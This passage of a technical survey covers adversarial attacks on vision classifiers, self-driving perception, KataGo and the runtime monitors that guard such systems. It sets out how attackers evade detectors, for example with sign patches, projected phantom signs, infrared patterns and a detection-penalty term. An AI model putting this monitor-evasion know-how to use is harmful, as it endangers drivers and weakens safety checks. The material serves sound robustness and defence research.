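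More computing power alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. People scored only about 90% in their small study, because a change of 8/255 is sometimes large enough on such small pictures that they no longer look like their original label.

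Defence also reduces ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with undefended ones. On unaltered images, the defended models were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar design. A maker who expects few attacks may reasonably choose an undefended model.

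### Why the written domain lets these inputs in

The ODD of the motorway feature described earlier sets limits on rain, visibility, road type and speed. Altering a camera frame by 8/255 changes none of them. Two images of the same scene have the same description in ISO's scheme, even if their pixel values differ. Norm-bounded examples are therefore usually among the declared and accepted inputs on which the system is unreliable.

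If the maker added a condition such as "no adversarially altered images", the system could not check it by comparing images, because it receives only the altered image and not the original. A condition that excluded every image within 8/255 of an error would be no better, because it would exclude the whole test set for the ordinary classifier with 0.0% robust accuracy.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for this closeness. They estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which is roughly the number of independent ways those images vary. The estimate for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas natural photographs of a class had a dimension of about 20 at most. A set with nearly as many dimensions as the whole space passes close to every image, including images of other classes. Across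 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't establish that dimension is the cause.

What an attacker can do with such inputs depends on whether they control the pixels. Users of a service that classifies uploaded pictures can set every pixel. An attacker would have to break into a car's software to alter its camera frames digitally, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to cause harm. Attacks on cars therefore tend to alter the scene in front of the camera.

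### What errors under random noise reveal

Cameras add random noise to their images, especially in poor light, so a maker may test a classifier on noisy images without any attacker in mind. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that such a test also indicates how close the nearest adversarial example is.

Take a correctly classified image and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n values. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the clean image, in the ordinary straight-line sense of distance. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has.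 The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and so

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 from the original image. The noisy copies are typically about 24 times further away, at σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. A distance of 0.23 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values changes each value by roughly one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

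If the maker cuts the classifier's error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error only doubles, to 0.48.

The formula assumes a flat boundary. Without that assumption, it doesn't guarantee how close the clean image is to an error. Suppose a classifier errs only on images more than 5.71 from the clean one. About 1% of the noisy copies are that far away, so its error rate is the same as before, but its nearest error is 5.71 away instead of 0.23. For a boundary of any shape, Ford and colleagues show that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. An attacker can rely on this bound only when starting from a noisy copy rather than the clean image.

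Real networks were fairly close to the flat case. When Ford and colleagues compared the predicted distances with the nearest errors an attack could find, most test images lay near the predicted line, though individual images could be far from it. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest image the model would label a miniature poodle was at a distance of 0.246, but the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an image at 0.024, which the model labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. Adversarial training pushed errors further away than the formula predicted. One adversarially trained model for handwritten digits became more resistant to small changes but no more accurate in noise.

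Testing a classifier with random noise of the wrong size can give a misleading picture of its vulnerability to attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed this with German traffic signs in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained networks to tell pairs of signs apart and successfully attacked about 77% of the test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image, up to twice the size of the successful attack. Only 0.36% of those images were misclassified even once.

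This is compatible with Ford's formula. These images have 2,700 values, so when random noise is twice as large as the attack, only a tiny part of it points at the boundary, which lies about 26 standard deviations away. With noise ten times as large as the attack, 36% of the vulnerable images failed at least once. If the boundaries were flat, about one in 5,000 would be expected to fail, so either the boundaries curve towards the image or the attack missed some closer errors. To learn about attacks from a noise test, a maker has to use noise far larger than the attacks and measure the error rate instead of checking whether the system passes.

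### Printed patches on traffic signs

An attacker without access to a car's software can print a pattern and stick it on a sign. The calculation is much the same as before, except that the attacker may change a small area by any amount and the pattern must work from many distances and angles. Such a patch is plainly visible, though a passer-by may take it for graffiti. (Attackers have also used light and projected images.)

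*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports the largest test of such patches on commercially available cars. Wang and colleagues tested four car models from brands popular in the US, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs; one recognised both. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that make a sign undetectable. They could not see inside the commercial systems, so they calculated each patch on two public substitute models and relied on the patches transferring to the cars.

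The researchers drove the cars on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, measured the light to keep it steady, and placed the signs as US traffic law requires. A written ODD would be unlikely to exclude any of this unless it specified what condition the signs must be in.

The team ran 30 tests, three times each, covering every combination of five car-and-sign pairs, three attacks and two substitutes. The patch never worked in 28 of the tests and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. The published rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. One of the two successful attacks had originally transferred only 18.9% of the time, while the attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed against every car.

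The low average is good news for owners of the other three cars, but anyone who knew which car was vulnerable could use one of the two patches that worked. Three runs are also few, since a patch that worked 60% of the time would fail all three about 6% of the time. For safety, the cars drove at 5 mph, which gave their cameras far longer to recognise each sign than they would have had on a street.

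Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes all sales by the brands they tested, so it relies on each brand's other models behaving like the one tested.

Hiding a stop sign from the system matters less when the system only displays signs to a driver, who can still see the real one. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that in more automated vehicles, perception errors pass directly into planning and control, with little or no human oversight.

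### How remembering a sign changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suggest that the patches failed so often partly because the cars keep detected signs in memory. To test for this, they displayed a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models treated the sign as present until they had passed its position.

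With such a memory, someone who wants to hide a sign must fool the car at every moment at which it could detect the sign. Someone who wants to conjure up a false sign needs to succeed only once. If each of m moments is fooled independently with probability x, hiding succeeds with probability xᵐ and conjuring with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. For ten moments the results are:

| Chance of fooling the car at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Conjuring a false one |
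|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost always |
| 99% | 90% | almost always |

The moments are unlikely to be independent in practice, since the patch and the light barely change from one second to the next. If the car were fooled at either all ten moments or none, a 90% chance would stay at 90% for both attacks. Real cases presumably lie between this and full independence.

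Measurements on academic models show that an attack that is weak over one range of distances can be much less effective overall. One patch, made with full knowledge of the model, hid a stop sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but only 10% at 5 to 10 metres, and averaged 56.8% across all distances. When Wang and colleagues accounted for a system's memory of signs it had already detected, the patch's estimated success fell to 6.6%.

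The road tests give this explanation less support. The one car without a memory for signs recognised the stop sign despite all six patches, while the car that two patches fooled had such a memory. With so few cars, other differences between their systems could easily outweigh the effect of memory. The team also tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars. For conjured signs, they estimated a 64% success rate for one transfer attack on academic models, compared with 12% for the hiding attack from the same original paper.

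A maker could require the car to detect a sign at two separate moments before remembering it. If the ten moments are again independent, an attacker with a 10% chance of faking a sign at each moment would then succeed 26% of the time instead of 65%. But an attacker with a 90% chance of hiding a real sign at each moment would succeed 74% of the time instead of 35%.

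## Inputs and situations outside the declared conditions

Researchers limit the size of pixel changes mainly for convenience, because a picture with small enough changes keeps its original label without anyone having to relabel it. Real attackers have no reason to respect that limit, and *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed dropping it. The paper defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any input that people can label without doubt but that the model confidently mislabels. The attacker can alter an existing image, generate a new one or take a photograph.

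Brown and colleagues designed a contest in which a defender's model had to label each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. A model lost if it made even one confident error on an image that all the human judges had labelled the same way. To enter, it had to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly, so it could not abstain every time. Abstaining is a fallback, so the contest was a small test of whether a model can either act correctly or decline to act.

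These inputs are usually out-of-distribution, but in most of the cases below, the written ODD would have included them or been too vague for anyone to tell.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Google's Inception-v3 image classifier on 3D models of 30 objects, including 20 vehicles and items such as traffic lights. The classifier had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. When the researchers rotated and moved each object at random under three levels of light, the classifier was right only 3.09% of the time for the median object. The artificial images alone cannot explain these errors, because the classifier labelled 83% of ordinary views of the models correctly, compared with 77% of real photographs.

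That figure overstates the danger on a road, where buses are rarely upside down. Many of the random poses also placed the object far from the camera. But the researchers found errors close to familiar views too. When they tilted an object forwards or backwards from a pose the classifier had labelled correctly, the smallest tilt that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees, roughly the slope of a steep street.

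Two other ImageNet classifiers also mislabelled over 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence, and an object detector with different training data mislabelled 75.5%. Alcorn and colleagues suspect that the errors come partly from the training photographs, because people tend to photograph things from the usual angles. All these networks are now old, and the percentages should not be applied to current models, which learn from much larger datasets.

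Retraining one of the classifiers on random poses of the 30 objects cut its error rate on them from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error rate on seven objects it had not seen was still 89.2%. It had apparently learned what the 30 objects look like from all sides, and little about how objects in general look when turned over.

The ODD of the motorway feature described earlier includes "other motor vehicles, moving or queuing". An overturned bus is neither moving nor queuing, so a strict reader could call it excluded, but a car approaching it at 70 km/h would still have to avoid it. Alcorn and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot just reject an object it fails to recognise, because it must still estimate enough about the object to avoid it. Low confidence would have given some warning, as the classifier's typical confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right. However,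 errors with a confidence of at least 0.7 occurred throughout the range of poses, and an attacker would choose poses that cause such errors.

### Projected signs and invisible light

A camera records a flat image, so a picture of a pedestrian can look much like a pedestrian. In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers flew a drone with a projector near a car that had a Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit that displays speed limits and warnings to the driver. On a city road with a limit of 30 km/h, the unit read a speed limit sign projected by the drone as 90 km/h. The researchers also projected 21 unusual limits. The unit ignored 15 of them, including 27 and 200, but it read 69 as 60 and 180 as 110. It seems to have matched some impossible signs to the nearest plausible value instead of rejecting them.

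Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues call such images phantoms, and showed in *Phantom of the ADAS* that they can also make a car brake. When they projected a pedestrian onto the road, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked for it. In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* (2021), they describe a test in which they placed a 42-inch television on a campus road to stand in for a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement with a stop sign inserted for half a second. Autopilot detected the sign and stopped the car in the middle of the road. The team later got the sign's duration down to 125 milliseconds, which a human driver could easily miss.

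The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance and detected no solid object where the phantom appeared, but the car braked anyway. Nassi and colleagues think Tesla probably chose to treat any doubtful object as real as a precaution. That policy is sensible when false detections are accidental and rare, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than hitting a pedestrian. It is harder to justify once somebody can cause unnecessary stops at will on a busy road.

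Mobileye did not accept that its product had a fault. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* reports that, according to the researchers, the company replied that the system "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough". Tesla declined to comment because some of the research had used an experimental feature for recognising stop signs. Mobileye is right that the unit did what it was built to do. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which includes a test with false lane lines projected onto a track, likewise classes phantoms as an exploitation of what a model is meant to do. But if a specification requires a system to recognise stop signs without requiring the signs to be real, the driver has a car that stops for a sign shown in an advertisement.

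More recent attacks make the images harder for people to see, or harder for the car to respond to in time. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic images, which are distorted so that they look like the intended object only from a particular position. In a driving simulator, the attack succeeded every time in sunny and cloudy conditions once the car was 7 to 8 metres away, and 50% to 100% of the time at 4 to 7 metres in the evening and at night. A car travelling at 50 mph covers 7.5 metres in about a third of a second, so even a system that recognised the trick would have almost no time to correct itself. These results are simulated, and the road tests of printed patches showed that success rates can be much lower on commercial cars.

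*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack that uses light cameras detect but people do not. The researchers printed patterns on transparent film for about ten US cents each and shone a 12-watt infrared lamp through them onto road signs. In an outdoor test, a classifier mistook a yield sign for a priority road sign, which gives the driver right of way, 70% of the time. The patterns were clear on camera in ambient light of up to 1,100 lux, roughly that of a heavily overcast day and far below full sunlight. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) replaces the fixed pattern with an infrared display that the attacker can change and switch on when needed, so the attack could affect only one car.

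Attackers can target face recognition systems as well as cars. *Ghost Attack* (2026) adapts a nineteenth-century optical illusion to fool these systems, without access to the model or to the person the attacker imitates.

A maker could add "no projected images" to an ODD, but the driver could not check this condition when a sign appears for only an eighth of a second. Excluding roads with digital billboards would be easier to enforce with a map, but it would not stop projections from a drone. The system is better placed to detect a phantom, which has no depth of its own, may vanish at once, and may contradict the map. A car that responded only to signs that stayed in view for a full second would ignore the half-second advertisement. However, it would travel about 13 metres during the wait at 30 mph, and an attacker with a projector could leave the image on for longer.

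Nassi and colleagues built a detector that assesses an object's light, context, surface and depth from camera images alone, and reported a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. For infrared attacks, a lens filter that blocks infrared should remove the pattern, but the camera would also lose any benefit it gets from infrared in the dark. Cars that rely entirely on cameras, such as Teslas running Full Self-Driving, cannot use the simplest check, which is to compare the camera images with data from a different kind of sensor.

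### Meaningless images

Brown's definition leaves out pictures that show nothing at all, because human judges could not agree on a label. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) found that classifiers often label such pictures with near certainty. The researchers made these "fooling images" with an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly altered a collection of images and kept, for each class, the image that the network placed in that class with the highest confidence.

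When the algorithm altered pixels individually, it produced images that looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence of AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, was 21.59% for these images, although its confidence reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. When the algorithm instead altered a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, it produced regular patterns, and median confidence after 5,000 rounds was 88.11%, similar to the network's confidence in real photographs. Many of the patterns contained a feature of the target class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". A classifier learns whatever separates one class from the others, so stitching may be enough for it to label an image "baseball" even when there is no ball.

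Combining three networks with different designs did not stop the algorithm, which had to raise their average confidence and still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 classes. Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining networks with an extra class for fooling images. After 15 rounds of this on a network that reads handwritten digits, new images still reached 99.99%. Retraining worked better for ImageNet, where median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class, although people had bred them with the same kind of generator to look like real things. It had learned to detect the generator's style, which an attacker can change.

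Suppose the furniture shop lets customers upload photographs of damaged goods for a classifier to assess. If the written ODD is "photographs of furniture", static and coloured stripes are plainly outside it. The shop still needs a component to check whether each upload fits that description, and the classifier's own confidence is a poor basis for the check.

### Why confidence does not fall far from the data

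In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, eventually become more certain rather than less as inputs become less like anything in their training data.

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. A network built from weighted sums and ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For an input x and a positive number α, the point αx moves outwards in a straight line as α grows. The regions are convex, so a straight line cannot leave one and come back to it. Because there are finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one and stays there.

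From then on, the gap between the scores of classes 1 and 2 is

α(w₁ − w₂)·x + (b₁ − b₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two classes in that region and b₁ and b₂ are the constants. The second term stays fixed while the first grows in proportion to α. Unless the two classes happen to tie exactly, one score pulls further and further ahead. The network converts scores into confidence with the softmax function, which for two classes and a gap g gives 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). This approaches 100% as g grows.

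Suppose that the gap is 0.5 times the scale of the input, and that the training data lie at a scale of around 1:

| Scale of the input | Score gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

The input at scale 10 contains no better evidence for class 1 than the input at scale 1. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant, only moves the overconfidence to larger scales. Dividing by 5 lowers the confidence at scale 10 to 73%, but it is back at 99.3% by scale 50. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs also fails, because inputs at large scales still receive high confidence.

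The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, such as payment amounts or unscaled sensor readings. A written ODD is unusually effective for systems that take these inputs, because the maker can state a maximum and reject everything above it with a single line of code. Pixel values already have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, and Hein and colleagues tested them separately. They scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which typically took a factor of 8.1. They then clipped the values to the permitted range, and the classifier's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

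They also proposed a remedy for images. During training, an algorithm searches near random noise for the images that produce the highest confidence, and the network learns to give those images low confidence. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on this noise fell from 100% to 11.2%, close to the minimum of 10% for ten classes, and ordinary accuracy did not fall. But confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes, stayed at 76.4%, so a customer who uploads the wrong kind of photograph would probably still get a confident answer.

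*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives the network an extra class whose score is certain to exceed the others far from the training data. The paper proves that confidence in the original classes cannot then become arbitrarily high. The guarantee concerns very distant inputs, so it may not cover an overturned bus.

### Strange positions in Go

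In a game, an attacker can put an AI system in an unfamiliar situation by making legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained an adversarial policy, a way of playing designed to beat one particular opponent. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network for its likely moves, but had no access to the network's weights.

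The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version that did not look ahead, but lost all 1,000 games after KataGo was patched with a rule against premature passing. The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

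This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays much better than any human. At 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary is otherwise a weak player, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from its games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

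An ODD for KataGo would presumably be "legal games of Go", which would include every game in these experiments. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and those games apparently contained too few ring-shaped groups for it to learn how to judge them. Such groups are therefore far from its training data in the respect that matters, but they would still be inside its ODD. If its maker now excluded them, an opponent could disable the program by starting to build one.

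KataGo also failed to detect the danger in time. For most of a losing game, it typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Looking further ahead made the attack less successful but did not stop it. The researchers found that a few channels in one layer of the network responded very differently to positions with rings than to nearly identical positions without them. A monitor could perhaps use that signal, but only because someone had already identified what to look for.

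KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The other was a new Go program with a different network design, a vision transformer, in case the old design was the cause of the weakness. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defence. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives one further result.

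| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
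| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every adversary in the table used some variant of the ring. The variants look much the same to people, but a defence against one did not reliably work against the next. The December 2023 version also had an unrelated weakness. Another adversary got it to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games when that version examined 512 positions per move.

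The defences made attacks harder, as the 4% shows. They also worked very well against any attack that stayed the same, and repairing a known weakness took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a defender who wants to stay ahead has to do most of the attacker's computing too. But the adversary that won 81% of its games had used less than 5% of the computing that went into the program it beat.

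Later search methods need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on game-playing systems, describes one called MADRID, which does not need to train an adversary before looking for situations where a trained system fails. It belongs to the same family of algorithms as the one that produced Nguyen's fooling images. Testers could use it to collect a wider range of failures for training, which Tseng and colleagues suggest as one way to make a Go program robust.

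They also suggest letting the program keep learning while people are attacking it, so that an attack that worked once may later fail. They trained all their adversaries against a fixed program. This would be fairly easy to try on a Go server. A car that changed its behaviour in response to each attack would be much harder to approve, because its maker would have to show after every change that it still drove safely in all other situations.

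## Attacks on the monitor that checks whether conditions are met

Engineers who cannot make a model reliable on every unusual input can add a domain monitor. The monitor takes a measurement, compares it with a limit, and either lets the system proceed or starts the fallback.

The motorway feature described earlier measures rainfall, compares it with a limit, and either drives on or prompts the driver to take over. The furniture shop has no instrument that measures whether an uploaded photograph shows furniture. The classifier's confidence can also stay high on pictures unlike its training data, so the shop's monitor has to compute a separate score for how unfamiliar each picture is. The shop also has to choose a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. It might score 10,000 ordinary uploads and set the threshold so that 500 fall above it, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%. *EvoEye*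 (2026), a study of monitors for Baidu's Apollo driving software, uses thresholds meant to give false alarm rates of 1% and 5%.

The fallback determines how early the monitor must raise the alarm. A shop can refuse a photograph instantly and safely. But if a driver needs ten seconds to take over at 70 km/h, the car travels 194 metres first, which is almost all of the 200 metres of visibility that the motorway feature's ODD requires. A monitor that reacts only when a problem comes into view would leave hardly any time to spare.

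### What three monitors caught on a landing approach

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. A monitor of stated conditions checks whether the situation lies within the declared domain. A monitor of unfamiliar input checks whether the input resembles the training data. A monitor of model errors checks the model's output or internal values for signs that a particular answer is wrong.

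The researchers tried all three monitors on a small neural network that locates the runway in pictures taken during landing. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images were inside the written domain, and the researchers removed the rest. The monitor of stated conditions compared the aircraft's position and angles with permitted ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. The monitor of unfamiliar input measured each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and rejected pictures with extreme values. The monitor of model errors compared values in the network's last layer with those recorded when the network had been right.

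The test set had 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 other runways. All figures below except the last column are percentages of the whole set. The last column, which can be calculated from the others, gives the share of errors among the images the monitors let through.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
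| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Stated conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model errors | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors, with little overlap between them, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Only the monitor of model errors did clearly better than chance on its own.

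The comparison is a little unfair to the monitor of stated conditions, because every image outside the domain that the network happened to get right counts against the monitor. The monitors were also deliberately simple, and the one for stated conditions had no weather data. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too much for safety-critical use.

### Why most alarms are false

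Suppose a system receives a million inputs, 100 of which lie outside its domain. A monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would catch 95 of the outside inputs and miss five. It would also raise 49,995 false alarms on the other 999,900 inputs, so only about one alarm in 527 would be true.

If π is the share of inputs outside the domain, r the share of those that the monitor catches and f the false alarm rate, the share of true alarms is

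πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In a test set where half of the inputs lie outside the domain, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A maker who reports only that figure misleads readers about how the monitor will perform in operation. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million inputs in operation. The rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be correct, and a threshold that strict would normally let more outside inputs through.

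Checking 50,090 alarms at one minute each would take a person about 835 hours. A person who finds one real case in 527 will probably stop looking carefully, and the shop may then raise the threshold or ignore the alarms. In a car, a monitor that scores ten camera frames a second with a 5% false alarm rate would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The maker could require five alarms in a row before a handover, but that would help less than it seems to, because consecutive frames are similar and a false alarm in one makes a false alarm in the next more likely.

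The 95% catch rate offers no protection against an attacker who finds one of the five missed inputs and keeps sending it.

### Getting in and shutting down

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) distinguishes two aims for an attack on a detector of unfamiliar input. The attacker may want the detector to accept an unfamiliar input, so that the system acts when it should have stopped. For example, a car might be meant to slow down when its camera records something unfamiliar, such as fog. An attacker could alter the camera feed slightly so that the detector accepts the fog as familiar and the car keeps its speed. Alternatively, the attacker may want the detector to reject a familiar input, so that the service stops.

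An attacker who knows the detector can pursue either aim with the gradient method described earlier for classifiers. Each step lowers or raises the detector's score instead of raising the classifier's loss.

An attack on a monitor of stated conditions has to work differently, because the monitor's rule is usually simple and its inputs come from instruments. Someone could spray water on a car's rain sensor to cause a handover on a dry day, or cover the sensor to hide a storm. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify rule-based monitors, but a correct rule still gives the wrong result when the reading is false. According to *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), most research on runtime safety mechanisms assumes that nobody is manipulating the sensors.

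A stricter threshold makes it harder for an attacker to get inputs from outside the domain accepted, but easier to get inputs from within it rejected. An experiment by Dario and colleagues, who were not studying attacks, includes an extreme case. When they added the mildest of three levels of random noise to the runway pictures, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected 99.8% of them, even though the network still read 68% of the noisy pictures correctly. The researchers consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice, but an attacker could add the noise deliberately to shut the system down.

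The same monitor was weak against other kinds of image damage. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network got 38.6% of the pictures wrong, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors. An attacker would therefore choose blur to cause wrong answers and noise to cause a shutdown.

### How far detection falls

Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. An attacker can push the AUROC towards zero by making familiar images score as unfamiliar and unfamiliar images score as familiar. AUROC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise the large number of false alarms described above.

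Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and tested them on six other collections. The attacks changed each colour value by up to 8/255. These are the average AUROC figures for three of the detectors:

| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without attacks | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
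| ATOM, trained with attacks on unfamiliar images | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| HALO, trained with attacks on both | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

ATOM's results show that a defence against one of the attacker's two aims can leave a system almost defenceless against the other. HALO recovers most of the lost performance when the attacker changes only one group of images, but it scores about five points lower when there is no attack. When the attacker changes both groups, HALO does only modestly better than random guessing, and on CIFAR-100, whose images most resemble CIFAR-10's, it scores 48.9.

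Scores also vary widely around these averages from one image collection to another, and an attacker can choose which kind of unfamiliar image to send. With both groups under attack, ATD, another robustly trained detector, scored 95.5 when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits and 35.0 when they came from CIFAR-100.

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used a more practical measure, the share of unfamiliar images that get past a detector when its threshold produces 5% false alarms. Without an attack, the best detector that had no adversarial training let through 17.5% of unfamiliar images, so the 95% catch rate in the example above was generous. Under projected gradient descent, the same detector let through 75.0%. Their own robustly trained detector let through 22.5% without an attack and 28.7% with one. But their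 attacks target the classifier's label rather than the detector's score, which makes the test milder than Lyons Keenan and colleagues'.

*TriScore* (2026) tested a detector against attackers who wanted an input both misclassified and undetected. With a false alarm rate of 5%, attackers who ignored the detector succeeded on 16% to 77% of inputs, depending on the network, while those who balanced the two goals succeeded on 86% to 99%. Putting too much weight on avoiding detection made the attack worse, but an attacker can try several weights. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a detector that measures distances between a network's internal features caught all of a set of heavily altered images, but caught none once the attacker added a tiny penalty for that distance.

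This weakness has been known since at least 2017, when *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten proposed detectors and concluded that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. More recent detectors built on large pretrained vision models are still weak against an attacker who knows every component. The one in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) scored an AUROC of 55 to 67 under such an attack.

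Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose a defence that needs no retraining. It adds random noise to copies of the input, scores each copy, and uses the median and spread of the scores. Scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more. The method resists attacks in both directions and beats earlier methods by up to 40 points of AUROC. Stoica and colleagues attribute this partly to the calculation not using gradients. An attacker may be able to get round that by averaging gradients over many noisy copies, as the attack on the vision-model detector did.

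### Why detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

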